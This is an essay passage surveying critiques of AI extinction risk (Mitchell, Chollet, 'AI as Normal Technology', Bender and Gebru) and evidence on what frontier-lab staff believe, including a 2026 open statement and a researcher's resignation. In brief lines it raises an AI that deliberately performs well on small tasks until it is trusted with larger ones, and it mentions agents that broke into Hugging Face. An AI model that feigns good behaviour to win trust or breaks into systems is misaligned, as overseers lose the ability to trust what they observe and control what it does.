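Mitchell also argued, in the 2021 paper "Why AI Is Harder Than We Think", that people mistake success on a narrow task for a first step towards general intelligence, and assume that whatever is easy or hard for people is also easy or hard for machines. In *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, a record of her public discussion with Narayanan at Princeton, she describes asking ChatGPT to draw a room without an elephant. The picture it made had an elephant in it, but ChatGPT assured her that there was none. Narayanan explained that the chatbot and the image generator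 were separate programs, so the chatbot couldn't see the picture.

The example shows that it is wrong to assume a fluent chatbot knows what it is doing. But it also shows that a ridiculous mistake may come from how engineers connected two programs, and may disappear once they connect them differently.

The title of Mitchell's Yale Review essay, *Jagged Intelligence*, is a common name for this mixture of strengths and weaknesses. Jaggedness makes AI harder to rely on, but it does little to protect against loss of control. In Carlsmith's version of the risk argument, a machine can be dangerous without being good at everything. Anyone who accepts Mitchell's criticisms has good reason to support careful testing of what models can and can't do, because a high score on one task is weak evidence of ability on another.

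### Chollet on the limits of self-improvement

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, published an essay in 2017 called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes Chollet's own summary, which says that intelligence is "situational". Chollet argues that a brain is one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. In his view, the environment is what currently limits human intelligence, and most of that intelligence is in civilisation rather than in individual brains. He concludes that a cleverer brain on its own would achieve less than people expect.

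He accepts that AI can improve itself, calling recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" in the podcast clip *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*. But he argues that nothing exists in isolation, so improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

A rule that computer engineers call Amdahl's law shows how strong this effect can be. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, and the rest takes as long as before, then:

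overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does 90% of AI research a hundred times faster, the whole process becomes about nine times faster, and even doing that 90% instantly would make it only ten times faster. Experiments that take weeks to run, or decisions that people insist on making themselves, could easily account for the remaining 10%.

But a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of progress into a year, which is roughly what Chan and colleagues mean by an intelligence explosion. A bottleneck can rule out infinite speed and still leave people far too little time to react. Chollet's argument is reassuring only if bottlenecks take effect early enough to keep r, Chan and colleagues' measure of the returns to research effort, at or below 1 when it includes everything that research depends on. They think a shortage of computing power might do this, so the disagreement is about measurable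 quantities.

His claim about civilisation has a counterexample. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from its rules alone, without studying human games. After three days of playing against itself, it beat the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. But Go is unusually well suited to this kind of learning, because a computer can play millions of games without waiting for the outside world. Biologists have to wait for experiments, and AI research is somewhere in between.

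Chollet now thinks capable AI is closer than he once did. In December 2024, when OpenAI's model o3 did well on his ARC test, a set of puzzles meant to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems, he called it a genuine advance. In 2025 he shortened his forecast for AGI from about ten years to about five. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he still thinks making models bigger has reached its limits, and that he expects progress from systems that adapt to new problems and work out solutions much as a programmer would.

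So he now largely accepts premise 1, that AI far more capable than people may come soon. He rejects only an intelligence explosion, which the risk argument doesn't depend on. If he is right about bottlenecks, safety researchers will have more time to learn from each generation of AI before the next arrives, so their work will be more likely to succeed.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor made the fullest case that highly capable AI need not become powerful. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean trivial. They reject treating AI as something like a separate species.

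"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes the invention of a method from the development of products that use it, and both from the adoption of those products, which is slow. Factories took about four decades to get much benefit from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. AI faces similar delays, especially where mistakes are dangerous. For example, a hospital will not let a model run its intensive care unit just because the model has passed a medical exam.

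Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability, which is what it can do, from its power, which is its ability to change the world. A model might draft a better contract than any lawyer, but it can't sign it unless somebody gives it the authority. The people who grant that authority can also limit it, with audits, monitoring, restricted permissions and automatic cut-offs. Companies have their own reasons to set these limits, and they will want to see a system behave well in small matters before they trust it with large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt premise 3 because they expect people to notice and contain failures before they become irreversible.

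They also think developers rely too much on making the model itself safe. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell from the text whether the request comes from a marketing department or from a criminal who plans to add a malicious link. The email provider can check the link, so a spam filter is better placed to stop the crime. This is the idea behind resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm whether or not a given model is well behaved. Restricting advanced AI to a few companies is a more brittle defense, since one leak can defeat it.

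Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. In a heading in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warn that readers drawn to their thesis by disappointment with GPT-5 may not have understood it. News about what models can do therefore threatens their thesis less than it would a bet against LLMs.

The best reply to the normal-technology view is that an AI system might take power that nobody chose to give it. Hugging Face never adopted the agents that broke into it, and had no chance to test them on small tasks first. A model that can find flaws in software can use them to break into systems. Defenders of the view can answer that the attack did little economic damage. Resilience worked in that case, but the next attackers may be more capable.

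A good record on small tasks is also weaker evidence than it seems. The coin-collecting agent had a perfect training record too. An AI system that understood why people were testing it could deliberately do well on small tasks until people trusted it with bigger ones.

Institutions will also do less to slow AI down inside the labs, because a lab can use a new model in its own research at once, without waiting for hospitals, courts or schools to change. Anthropic has handed its own research to AI quickly, which suggests that adoption can be fast when the developer is also the customer. If the main danger is AI that speeds up AI research, slow adoption elsewhere gives only limited protection.

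The essay has drawn criticism from two sides. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suspects that the essay is popular because people want it to be true, and calls for urgent progress on governance and alignment. Watters (2026), who writes critically about technology in education, objects to the word "normal" in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*. To someone who wants to keep AI out of schools, calling it normal can sound like telling people to get used to it.

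### What "The missing quadrant" concedes

In November 2026, Narayanan, Kapoor and the researcher Rishi Bommasani announced a non-profit called the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) sorts opinions by whether people take AI's transformative potential seriously and whether they take seriously the bottlenecks between AI's abilities and its effects.

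The essay answers yes to both questions. People who say yes only to the first expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle. The essay places many chief executives of AI companies in this group, along with some of their fiercest critics, who see slowing the technology as the main way to stay safe. People who say yes only to the second treat existing professions and institutions as fixed and want AI to fit around them.

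Its main example is drug development. Superintelligence may design drugs quickly, but clinical trials still take years. Some people would stop at the conclusion that a cure for nearly every disease is not imminent, but Kapoor and colleagues also want to ask whether trials could become faster without becoming less safe.

The new essay gives some ground to people who worry about AI risk. It predicts that capabilities will keep improving quickly and that highly capable models will remain widely available. It describes the period ahead as turbulent and says that institutions need serious reform to keep working. It also treats recursive self-improvement as serious enough to test for. The word "transformative" is not one of these concessions, since the 2025 essay already compared AI with electricity.

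The essay argues that most such tests use tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has advanced rapidly. It describes a "growing chasm" between these tasks and open-ended work. In its authors' first trials, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected research papers written by AI agents. The group plans to repeat the trials with better models to get early warning if this changes.

This test is useful because its results could count against the people running it, but it may give the warning late. An AI system could greatly speed up a lab's work by writing code and running experiments long before it could produce a good paper on its own. The two sides now agree on a lot. For example, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026), a podcaster who expects superintelligence by 2030, agrees that today's models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less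 productive. He thinks the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work is "totally wrong."

The essay calls alignment only one part of a broad set of defenses and doesn't accept that it is the main task. It calls resilience the most neglected part. This argument would support a good deal of safety work, including independent tests of automated research and preparation for attacks by badly behaved models, but would count against a safety plan that has no second line of defense if alignment fails.

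### Present harms and the charge of ideology

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, called language models "stochastic parrots" in a 2021 paper with two colleagues. They meant that a model strings words together according to probability, without reference to their meaning. On this view, the success of chatbots doesn't support premise 1, because people are imagining a mind behind the text.

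Aaronson, a computer scientist, used the phrase ironically in his headline about the Riemann proof, then had to explain the irony to readers who thought he was insulting the machines. The proof shows that "parrot" is a bad guide to what a model can do, though it doesn't settle whether Claude understands anything. The risk argument depends on what AI systems do, since a system that attacks a computer can cause harm even if it has no concept of a computer.

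Bender's argument about priorities doesn't depend on the parrot comparison. In a 2023 Scientific American article, she and the sociologist Alex Hanna asked readers to focus on "real harm" over "end-of-humanity hype". They meant wrongful arrests, growing surveillance, deepfake pornography and automated decisions that discriminate against people in housing or health care. These harms already have victims, and the companies that sold the systems and the police forces or landlords that chose to use them are responsible.

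This argument about responsibility is the strongest part of their case. If people talk about AI as a creature that might turn on its makers, the makers seem less responsible for what it does. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises a similar concern that institutions may exaggerate how independent AI systems are and so obscure the human decisions behind them. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, made the same point when he called the Hugging Face hack the "responsibility of OpenAI management". One can agree with him and still think that OpenAI's managers do not know how to control their agents.

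In a 2024 paper, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who once worked on existential risk and now criticises the field, traced the ideas behind the pursuit of AGI. They named a cluster of movements TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists, for example, want to use technology to go beyond human limits, and longtermists give great weight to the very large number of people who might live in the future. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share roots in twentieth-century eugenics and inspire both the people racing to build AGI and those warning that it could kill everyone.

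They are right that the two groups share a lot of history. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had founders who worried about AGI and set out to build it. Ideology may also help explain why some donors fund AI safety rather than work on poverty or disease. But the origin of an argument doesn't show whether it is true. Norbert Wiener warned about machines that pursue the wrong purpose in 1960, decades before effective altruism existed. People can also object to a technology that might kill people alive today without caring about the distant future.

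Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument, separate from their historical one. They argue that engineers test a bridge or a medical device against its intended job, but AGI is supposed to do everything, so nobody can specify all the conditions to test it in. Gebru and Torres would rather have developers build systems for particular tasks, with limits that people can check. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites them among researchers who dispute the values and scientific standing of claims about AGI.

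That argument makes general-purpose AI look more dangerous. It is close to premise 2, and someone worried about loss of control could accept all of it. Suleyman's plan for Microsoft to build systems that mostly specialise in one field is partly in line with what Gebru and Torres recommend.

### Whether warnings of extinction distract people

The claim that extinction talk crowds out concern about present harms is partly empirical, and Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested it in three online experiments in 2024. The experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), included 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 of them British.

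Some participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would read different content in the same tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were in the next ten years, and how large their impact would be.

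The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The estimated changes in those ratings were:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (P = 0.00) | not reported | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
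| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | not reported | not reported | +0.14 (P = 0.56) |
| Their likelihood (1–10) | not reported | +0.36 (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |
| Their impact (1–10) | not reported | −0.42 (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |

The researchers adjusted the P values for the large number of hypotheses they tested, and a value below 0.05 is the usual threshold for taking a result seriously. The only result that points towards distraction came from Study 2, where people who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would have a smaller impact. That result just missed the threshold and did not reappear in the larger Study 3. The only result that clearly passed the threshold points the other way, because extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of immediate harm. Participants in Study 3 considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones,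 whatever they had read.

This is good evidence against the idea that a frightening headline distracts readers from bias or job losses, but it can't show whether years of such headlines would. The participants also rated each risk separately, so they could worry more about all of them at once, whereas a government with one AI bill to pass or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose which risks to address.

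Bender and Hanna's complaint is largely about those choices. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction among individuals, but treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators as an open question. It cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

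*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looked beyond individual opinion and found the claim that existential risk distracts from immediate harms "largely unsupported". It reports that attention to immediate harms in policy and public debate had not fallen as talk of existential risk grew, and in some cases had risen. This is somewhat reassuring, but attention to immediate harms might have risen further without that talk. A better test would compare how much money and staff time particular regulators or foundations gave to immediate harms before and after they took up existential risk.

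Even if extinction and AI's present harms do compete for attention, that would not show which deserves more of it. In 2023 an editorial in Nature told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The 2024 article *Big bang, low bar* replied that, as a basic principle of risk management, the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. So critics who want extinction off the agenda have to show that it is extremely unlikely, not just speculative.

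The political left, where many present-harms critics have their readers, is also divided. In February, Kagan-Kans (2026) complained in *The left is missing out on AI* that the left had decided to hate, mock and ignore the technology all at once. In September, Futrelle (2026) told readers of The Nation, a left-wing magazine, to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*.

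Philosophers have also questioned whether the two sets of risks belong to separate fields. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues against drawing a sharp line between catastrophic harms and other harms. In practice, much of the work overlaps. When the 2023 pause letter appeared, Bender, Gebru and their co-authors on the parrots paper responded by calling for transparency, accountability and rules requiring companies to document their training data. An outside auditor who can see how a company trained and tested a model could look for both racial bias and signs of deception. The critics would mostly fund the search for bias, while the labs' safety teams are more interested in detecting deception.

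## What people inside the labs believe

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 26,000 employees between them, according to LinkedIn, but there is no known representative survey of their views on AI risk. The evidence consists of a statement that more than 1,300 lab employees signed in the summer of 2026, a study of 25 interviews, and posts by people who resigned or responded to a resignation. All of it comes from people who chose to speak, so it is better at showing which beliefs exist inside the labs than how common they are.

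### What staff asked for in July 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, the statement Amodei and Pachocki signed, appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. The non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. Society may therefore need "the option to buy time". Competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the technical and governance tools to pace all of them together. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but don't specify what the tools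 would be.

The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, went further. He told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause". That is too sweeping, since some signatories wrote that they wanted a slowdown soon.

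The statement had 1,134 signatures on its first day and 1,324 by 2 August, when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it. Press reports in September still gave the number as "more than 1,300", so most signatories seem to have signed within a week.

Many of the signatories were senior, including five co-founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google's head of AI safety Anca Dragan. Others were recruiters, account managers and network engineers. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains the full list as a GitHub user saved it on the first day, with 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The remaining 18 worked at smaller labs or at companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. Nobody gave xAI as their employer.

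Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies, and that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language. An engineer at either company who signed was publicly agreeing with management, which takes little courage. Even so, almost a quarter of the signatories withheld their names.

### What the signing rates can show

The AI researcher Andrew Trask estimated what share of each company's staff had signed by the evening of 28 July. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced the figures:

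| Company | Employees on LinkedIn | Signatures | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% |
| All three | 26,259 | 1,095 | 4.2% |

Trask counted signatures by searching the statement's web page for each company's name. This method can count a person twice, because the names also appear next to signatories' comments. The error is small. With akrolsmir's counts from the same day, the rates would be 9.6% for Anthropic, 3.2% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind.

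The figure for Google DeepMind is even less reliable, because the signatories listed under "Google" include people from other parts of the company, such as a security executive at Google Cloud, while the headcount appears to cover only DeepMind. DeepMind's true rate is therefore probably below 1.9%, and the rate for Google as a whole would be far lower.

These percentages are weak lower bounds on the share of employees who are concerned. LinkedIn's headcounts cover everyone who lists the company as their employer, including salespeople who may never have heard of the statement. Trask also counted the signatures on the first day. If later signatures came from the same companies in the same proportions, Anthropic's rate would have risen to about 11% by August. A worried employee could also have had good reasons not to sign, such as distrust of the US government, fear of helping China, or a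 belief that the request was far too timid.

If everyone who signed was worried, between about 10% and 100% of people at Anthropic were worried. The figures don't show where in that range the true share falls, because people who didn't sign may have been very worried, indifferent or away.

Anthropic's signing rate was about three times OpenAI's. Its staff may well be more worried, given why its founders started the company. But Anthropic's chief executive and four other co-founders also signed, and employees are more likely to hear about a statement and feel comfortable signing it when their boss already has. A larger share of Anthropic's staff may also work in research, and the rates are consistent with all three explanations.

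### What the signatories believed

Signers did not have to believe that AI could cause extinction. The statement mentions systems beyond people's ability to understand or control, but not what those systems might do. Mowshowitz, who supported the statement, thought the drafters had deliberately and wisely left this out, separated preparing to act from acting, and used "pacing" instead of more loaded words such as "pause". A person could therefore sign while doubting premise 3 (a failure could be catastrophic and irreversible), as long as they thought AI might at some point advance too fast.

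Seventy people had added personal comments by the end of the first day, and their views varied widely. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared AI that builds better AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, wrote that building machines smarter than people without knowing how to control them was "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. An anonymous Anthropic employee said the debate inside the companies was about whether AI would advance itself beyond human control in two years or in four.

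Other signatories were much calmer. Jeremy Hadfield, also at Anthropic, did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, expected good outcomes but thought the chance of a catastrophe was high enough to take seriously. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that trying to control the pace of AI could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Vie McCoy of OpenAI opposed stopping and looked forward to sharing the galaxy with a "pantheon" of superintelligences.

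Some had other worries. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation to protect jobs, democracy and the environment as well as safety. An anonymous Meta employee thought people had exaggerated the hacking skills of the best models, but feared that even mediocre ones could attack hospitals and schools around the clock.

Only about six of the 70 comments explicitly mention human extinction, survival or disempowerment. That count doesn't measure how many signatories believed in those dangers, because most of the comments are a few sentences long and someone hoping to persuade the US government might leave out the most frightening part.

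The comments also show concern outside safety teams, whose members often took the job because they were worried. Nicholas Joseph leads Anthropic's work on pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns to predict text. He wrote that models now do more of his team's work every month, that he does not know where this will stop, and that a rapid acceleration could be dangerous. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, was "quite afraid" of every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown. Geoff Penington of OpenAI said that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, and now rather wished they were harder to find.

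### Soares's complaint about the wording

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, was glad the statement existed but thought it badly understated the danger. He objected first to its opening, where the signatories say AI could create a dramatically better future but that this "is not guaranteed". Soares described experts as divided between those who see a 2–20% chance that AI will destroy civilisation and those who put the chance above 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he argued, the authorities would close it immediately, and the engineers would look bad if they began their warning by praising the shorter commute.

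He also thought "emerging risks" would mean different things to different people. A member of the public might think of models that sometimes break out of a test, while a signatory might think of machines that replace humanity. The terms "security measures" and "oversight" bothered him because they make the problem sound manageable by ordinary means, and he expects such measures to be useless once recursive self-improvement is well under way. He would have asked for the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

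Mowshowitz preferred Soares's version of that sentence but thought many fewer people would have signed the statement if it had included the word "stop". The vague wording was probably necessary to get OpenAI's chief scientist and over a thousand others to sign, but it also makes the signatures poor evidence of how many of them fear extinction.

### Twenty-five interviews

Interviews can show more about what people think than signatures can. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, almost a year before the July statement. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and the researchers were promised anonymity. Seven worked at frontier labs, four used to work at one, nine were at universities, and five worked at start-ups, non-profits or large technology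 companies.

The team had invited 182 people and found the 25 who agreed in three ways:

- **Published papers (7 people).** They searched for terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion" and contacted authors on both sides of the debate.
- **Conference workshops (8 people).** The workshops covered subjects such as self-improving models and AI agents for science.
- **Personal contacts and recommendations (10 people).** Some contacts came through ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, a research training programme that also funded the study. The team asked people they had interviewed to suggest others, including people who might disagree with them.

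Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen thought it would make other AI risks worse, and 17 feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

Many of the same people doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion. In 16 interviews, the person interviewed gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, such as a shortage of computing power or good data. Since 20 of the 25 people in the study named automated research as a severe risk, at least 11 of them must also have expressed such doubts. The two views are compatible, since a person can prepare for a house fire without expecting one, but the overlap means that the 20 were not all predicting an intelligence explosion.

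The figure of 20 in 25 is also a poor estimate of opinion among AI researchers. People who publish on self-improving AI, or who have friends in an alignment programme, are more likely than others to have thought about the danger and to take it seriously. Another 157 people were invited but not interviewed. If none of them shared the concern, the share among everyone invited would be 11%, and if all of them did, it would be 97%. The interviewers also asked people to compare automated research with other AI risks, and somebody who thinks all those risks are modest can still say which is the worst. Field and colleagues did not claim to have found a consensus.

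### The divide between labs and universities

The interviews are more useful for showing how people reason. Most of the lab researchers saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research through steady improvement, whereas academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. One doctoral student doubted that language models could come up with ideas that change a field, partly because even experts can't recognise such ideas in advance.

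Everyone interviewed at a frontier lab said people there regularly discussed recursive self-improvement. One interviewee was impressed that the leaders "are aware of these worries and talk openly about them". The subject could be embarrassing at universities, and one doctoral student said anyone who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

The people interviewed suggested several explanations for this divide. One was that lab staff have better evidence. A former lab researcher said that people inside remember how weak the models were two years earlier, and which confident objections turned out to be false. Another was that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the labs. A third was that labs need investors' money and have reason to exaggerate what AI will soon do, while academics work in a culture that rewards criticism, and they remember decades of broken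 promises about AI.

If lab staff have better evidence, outsiders should give the staff's opinions extra weight. But selection and incentives would produce the same divide even if lab staff knew nothing that academics didn't. The best way to tell these explanations apart would be to ask researchers for their views before they join a lab and again a year or two later. If they were already worried when they arrived, the cause is selection. If they became worried afterwards, the cause could be what they saw there or pressure to agree with colleagues.

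So far, the lab researchers have been more accurate than the academics about how quickly automation would arrive. Anthropic estimates that by August 2026, AI did 26% of the company's research and development with only broad human oversight, a figure that would have surprised many of the academics. This does not show that the lab researchers are right about how dangerous such automation is.

The divide also had exceptions. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work. One lab researcher said self-improvement is already happening gradually, and complained that people treat it as something that will suddenly start working.

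### Jacob Coxon's resignation

PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving the company. He had spent three years working on pretraining to make models more capable, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing them of racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

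Coxon thought the two companies were failing in different ways. Calcalist quoted him as writing that at OpenAI "many have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought people at Anthropic understood the stakes but felt they had to get there first because they did not trust a rival to be as careful. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) left out "many" and applied the criticism to OpenAI's staff in general. The omission matters because hundreds of OpenAI employees had signed the July statement.

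His contrast fits the signing rates, but he was better placed to judge OpenAI than Anthropic, where he had worked for only four months. He told Axios' *Scoop* that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but he worried that it would because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He also thought staff were sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI and China, and that this helped them justify carrying on. He considered both companies' safety work inadequate given the pressure on the people doing it, though The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* noted that he had not called it fake.

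Coxon gave up money to leave Anthropic, which is good evidence that he meant what he wrote. The company's employees have to stay for six months before any of their shares vest, and he resigned two months short of that. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but his post accusing OpenAI of recklessness was unlikely to make those shares more valuable.

It is weaker evidence for his claim about everyone else, that AI's developers "earnestly believe" the technology could kill everyone before the decade ends. He added that executives and senior researchers tone down their language in the press and express more fear in private. Some critics read such warnings as marketing, which Coxon denied. But outsiders can't check private conversations, and someone frightened enough to quit may remember the frightening ones best.

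### Colleagues who backed him

Three safety researchers supported Coxon's account while still working at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Joe Benton called the account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

The most detailed reply came from Samuel Marks, who leads research on overseeing AI systems and was writing in a personal capacity. He made five points:

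1. AI developers believe that their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within the next few years.
2. They continue because of commercial incentives and because they think they are racing against less responsible developers.
3. Nobody can program an AI system to behave as its developers would like, and AI systems often misbehave severely.
4. Existing methods can nudge a system towards better behaviour but can't reliably align it. To the extent that there is a plan, it is to make AI systems good enough at alignment to align their successors.
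5. Many staff "desperately want to slow down".

These replies are more persuasive than an anonymous complaint. Hubinger admitted, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence. But all three people work on safety, where one would expect the most concern. "We" in Hubinger's post could mean his team, most of Anthropic or the whole field. "Could" is also vague, since someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% can both say that AI could kill everyone.

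Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* described months of conversations with dozens of people at Anthropic and OpenAI, who had sounded "increasingly spooked". Reporters don't choose their sources at random either, but this at least suggests that concern extends beyond the few people who post about it under their own names.

### Whether senior staff worry more

Marks also wrote that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If true, this matters because senior people know more about unreleased models and have more power to change what a company does.

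The July statement offers some support. Mowshowitz noted that while 4% signed across the three companies, a much larger share of the best-known people did. But he also thought the effort to collect signatures had focused on senior staff, and a chief scientist who gets a personal request is more likely to sign than an engineer who sees a link.

Even if Marks is right about Anthropic, what senior staff learned there may not be why they are worried. Seniority may mostly reflect when and why a person joined. The founders were worried before the company existed, and they probably attracted early employees who agreed with them, many of whom are senior now. Later recruits joined a large company, and some may have come for its fame and high pay.

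The claim fits Meta less well. Its chief scientist and its director of alignment and risk both signed the July statement, but Zuckerberg, who outranks them both, complained the following month that AI developers talked too much about doom.

### Earlier departures and the Right to Warn letter

Other researchers had left labs with warnings before Coxon did. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. He had concluded that general AI might be much closer than he had thought. A year later, Sutskever left OpenAI amid disputes over how much to prioritize safety. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI the same month, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike had lost faith in OpenAI's approach but was still willing to work at a frontier lab, and he later joined Anthropic, where he signed the July statement.

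Lichtenberg also counts Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril". His case is less clear because, as Gizmodo reported, he attributed the peril not only to AI or biological weapons but to "a whole series of interconnected crises". His resignation is therefore weak evidence of how likely he thought an AI catastrophe was.

Coxon's post got more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's. Lichtenberg rightly warns against treating this as evidence that Coxon's claim is more credible. The public had become more hostile to the AI industry between the two posts, and a claim can spread because other people are already sharing it.

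Staff had also organised before. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an open letter listing risks that ranged from deeper inequality to loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". They argued that employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking. They asked the companies for four commitments:

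1. Not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested shares or other earnings.
2. To set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation.
3. To let staff discuss risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against staff who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

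Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and all four who still worked there withheld their names. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current lab employee who signed by name. He is also on the 2026 list, as are William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, two former OpenAI employees who had since joined Anthropic.

Much of the hundredfold increase in signatories between 2024 and 2026 may reflect how much safer it had become to sign, so it does not show that the number of worried employees grew as much. The 2024 signatories were criticising their employers and feared retaliation. Those in 2026 were asking the government for help, with the approval of two of the biggest employers.

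### Staff who are not worried

Lab employees who publicly reject the danger are harder to find. Nolan, Lichtenberg and Axios all quoted colleagues of Coxon who backed him, but none who contradicted him. LeCun, who openly dismissed existential risk, no longer works at Meta. Among current staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, the closest to public disagreement comes from people like Hadfield and McCoy, who signed the July statement but said they did not consider the present pace dangerous or did not want AI development to stop.

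Many lab employees are almost certainly unworried. Coxon complained that many people at OpenAI had not taken the stakes to heart. One lab researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed said that workplace discussions of AI self-improvement include people who "are not believers in AGI or something".

Lab employees who doubt the risk have little reason to speak up. An engineer who thinks talk of extinction is silly can ignore it and get on with the job, while saying so in public would mean contradicting the chief executive. Their silence makes the labs look more unanimous than they probably are. The labs could run an anonymous poll of randomly chosen staff in a week. It could correct this impression, particularly if it asked about each premise of the risk argument separately and specified a date by which the catastrophe would have to happen.

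## What AI researchers at large believe

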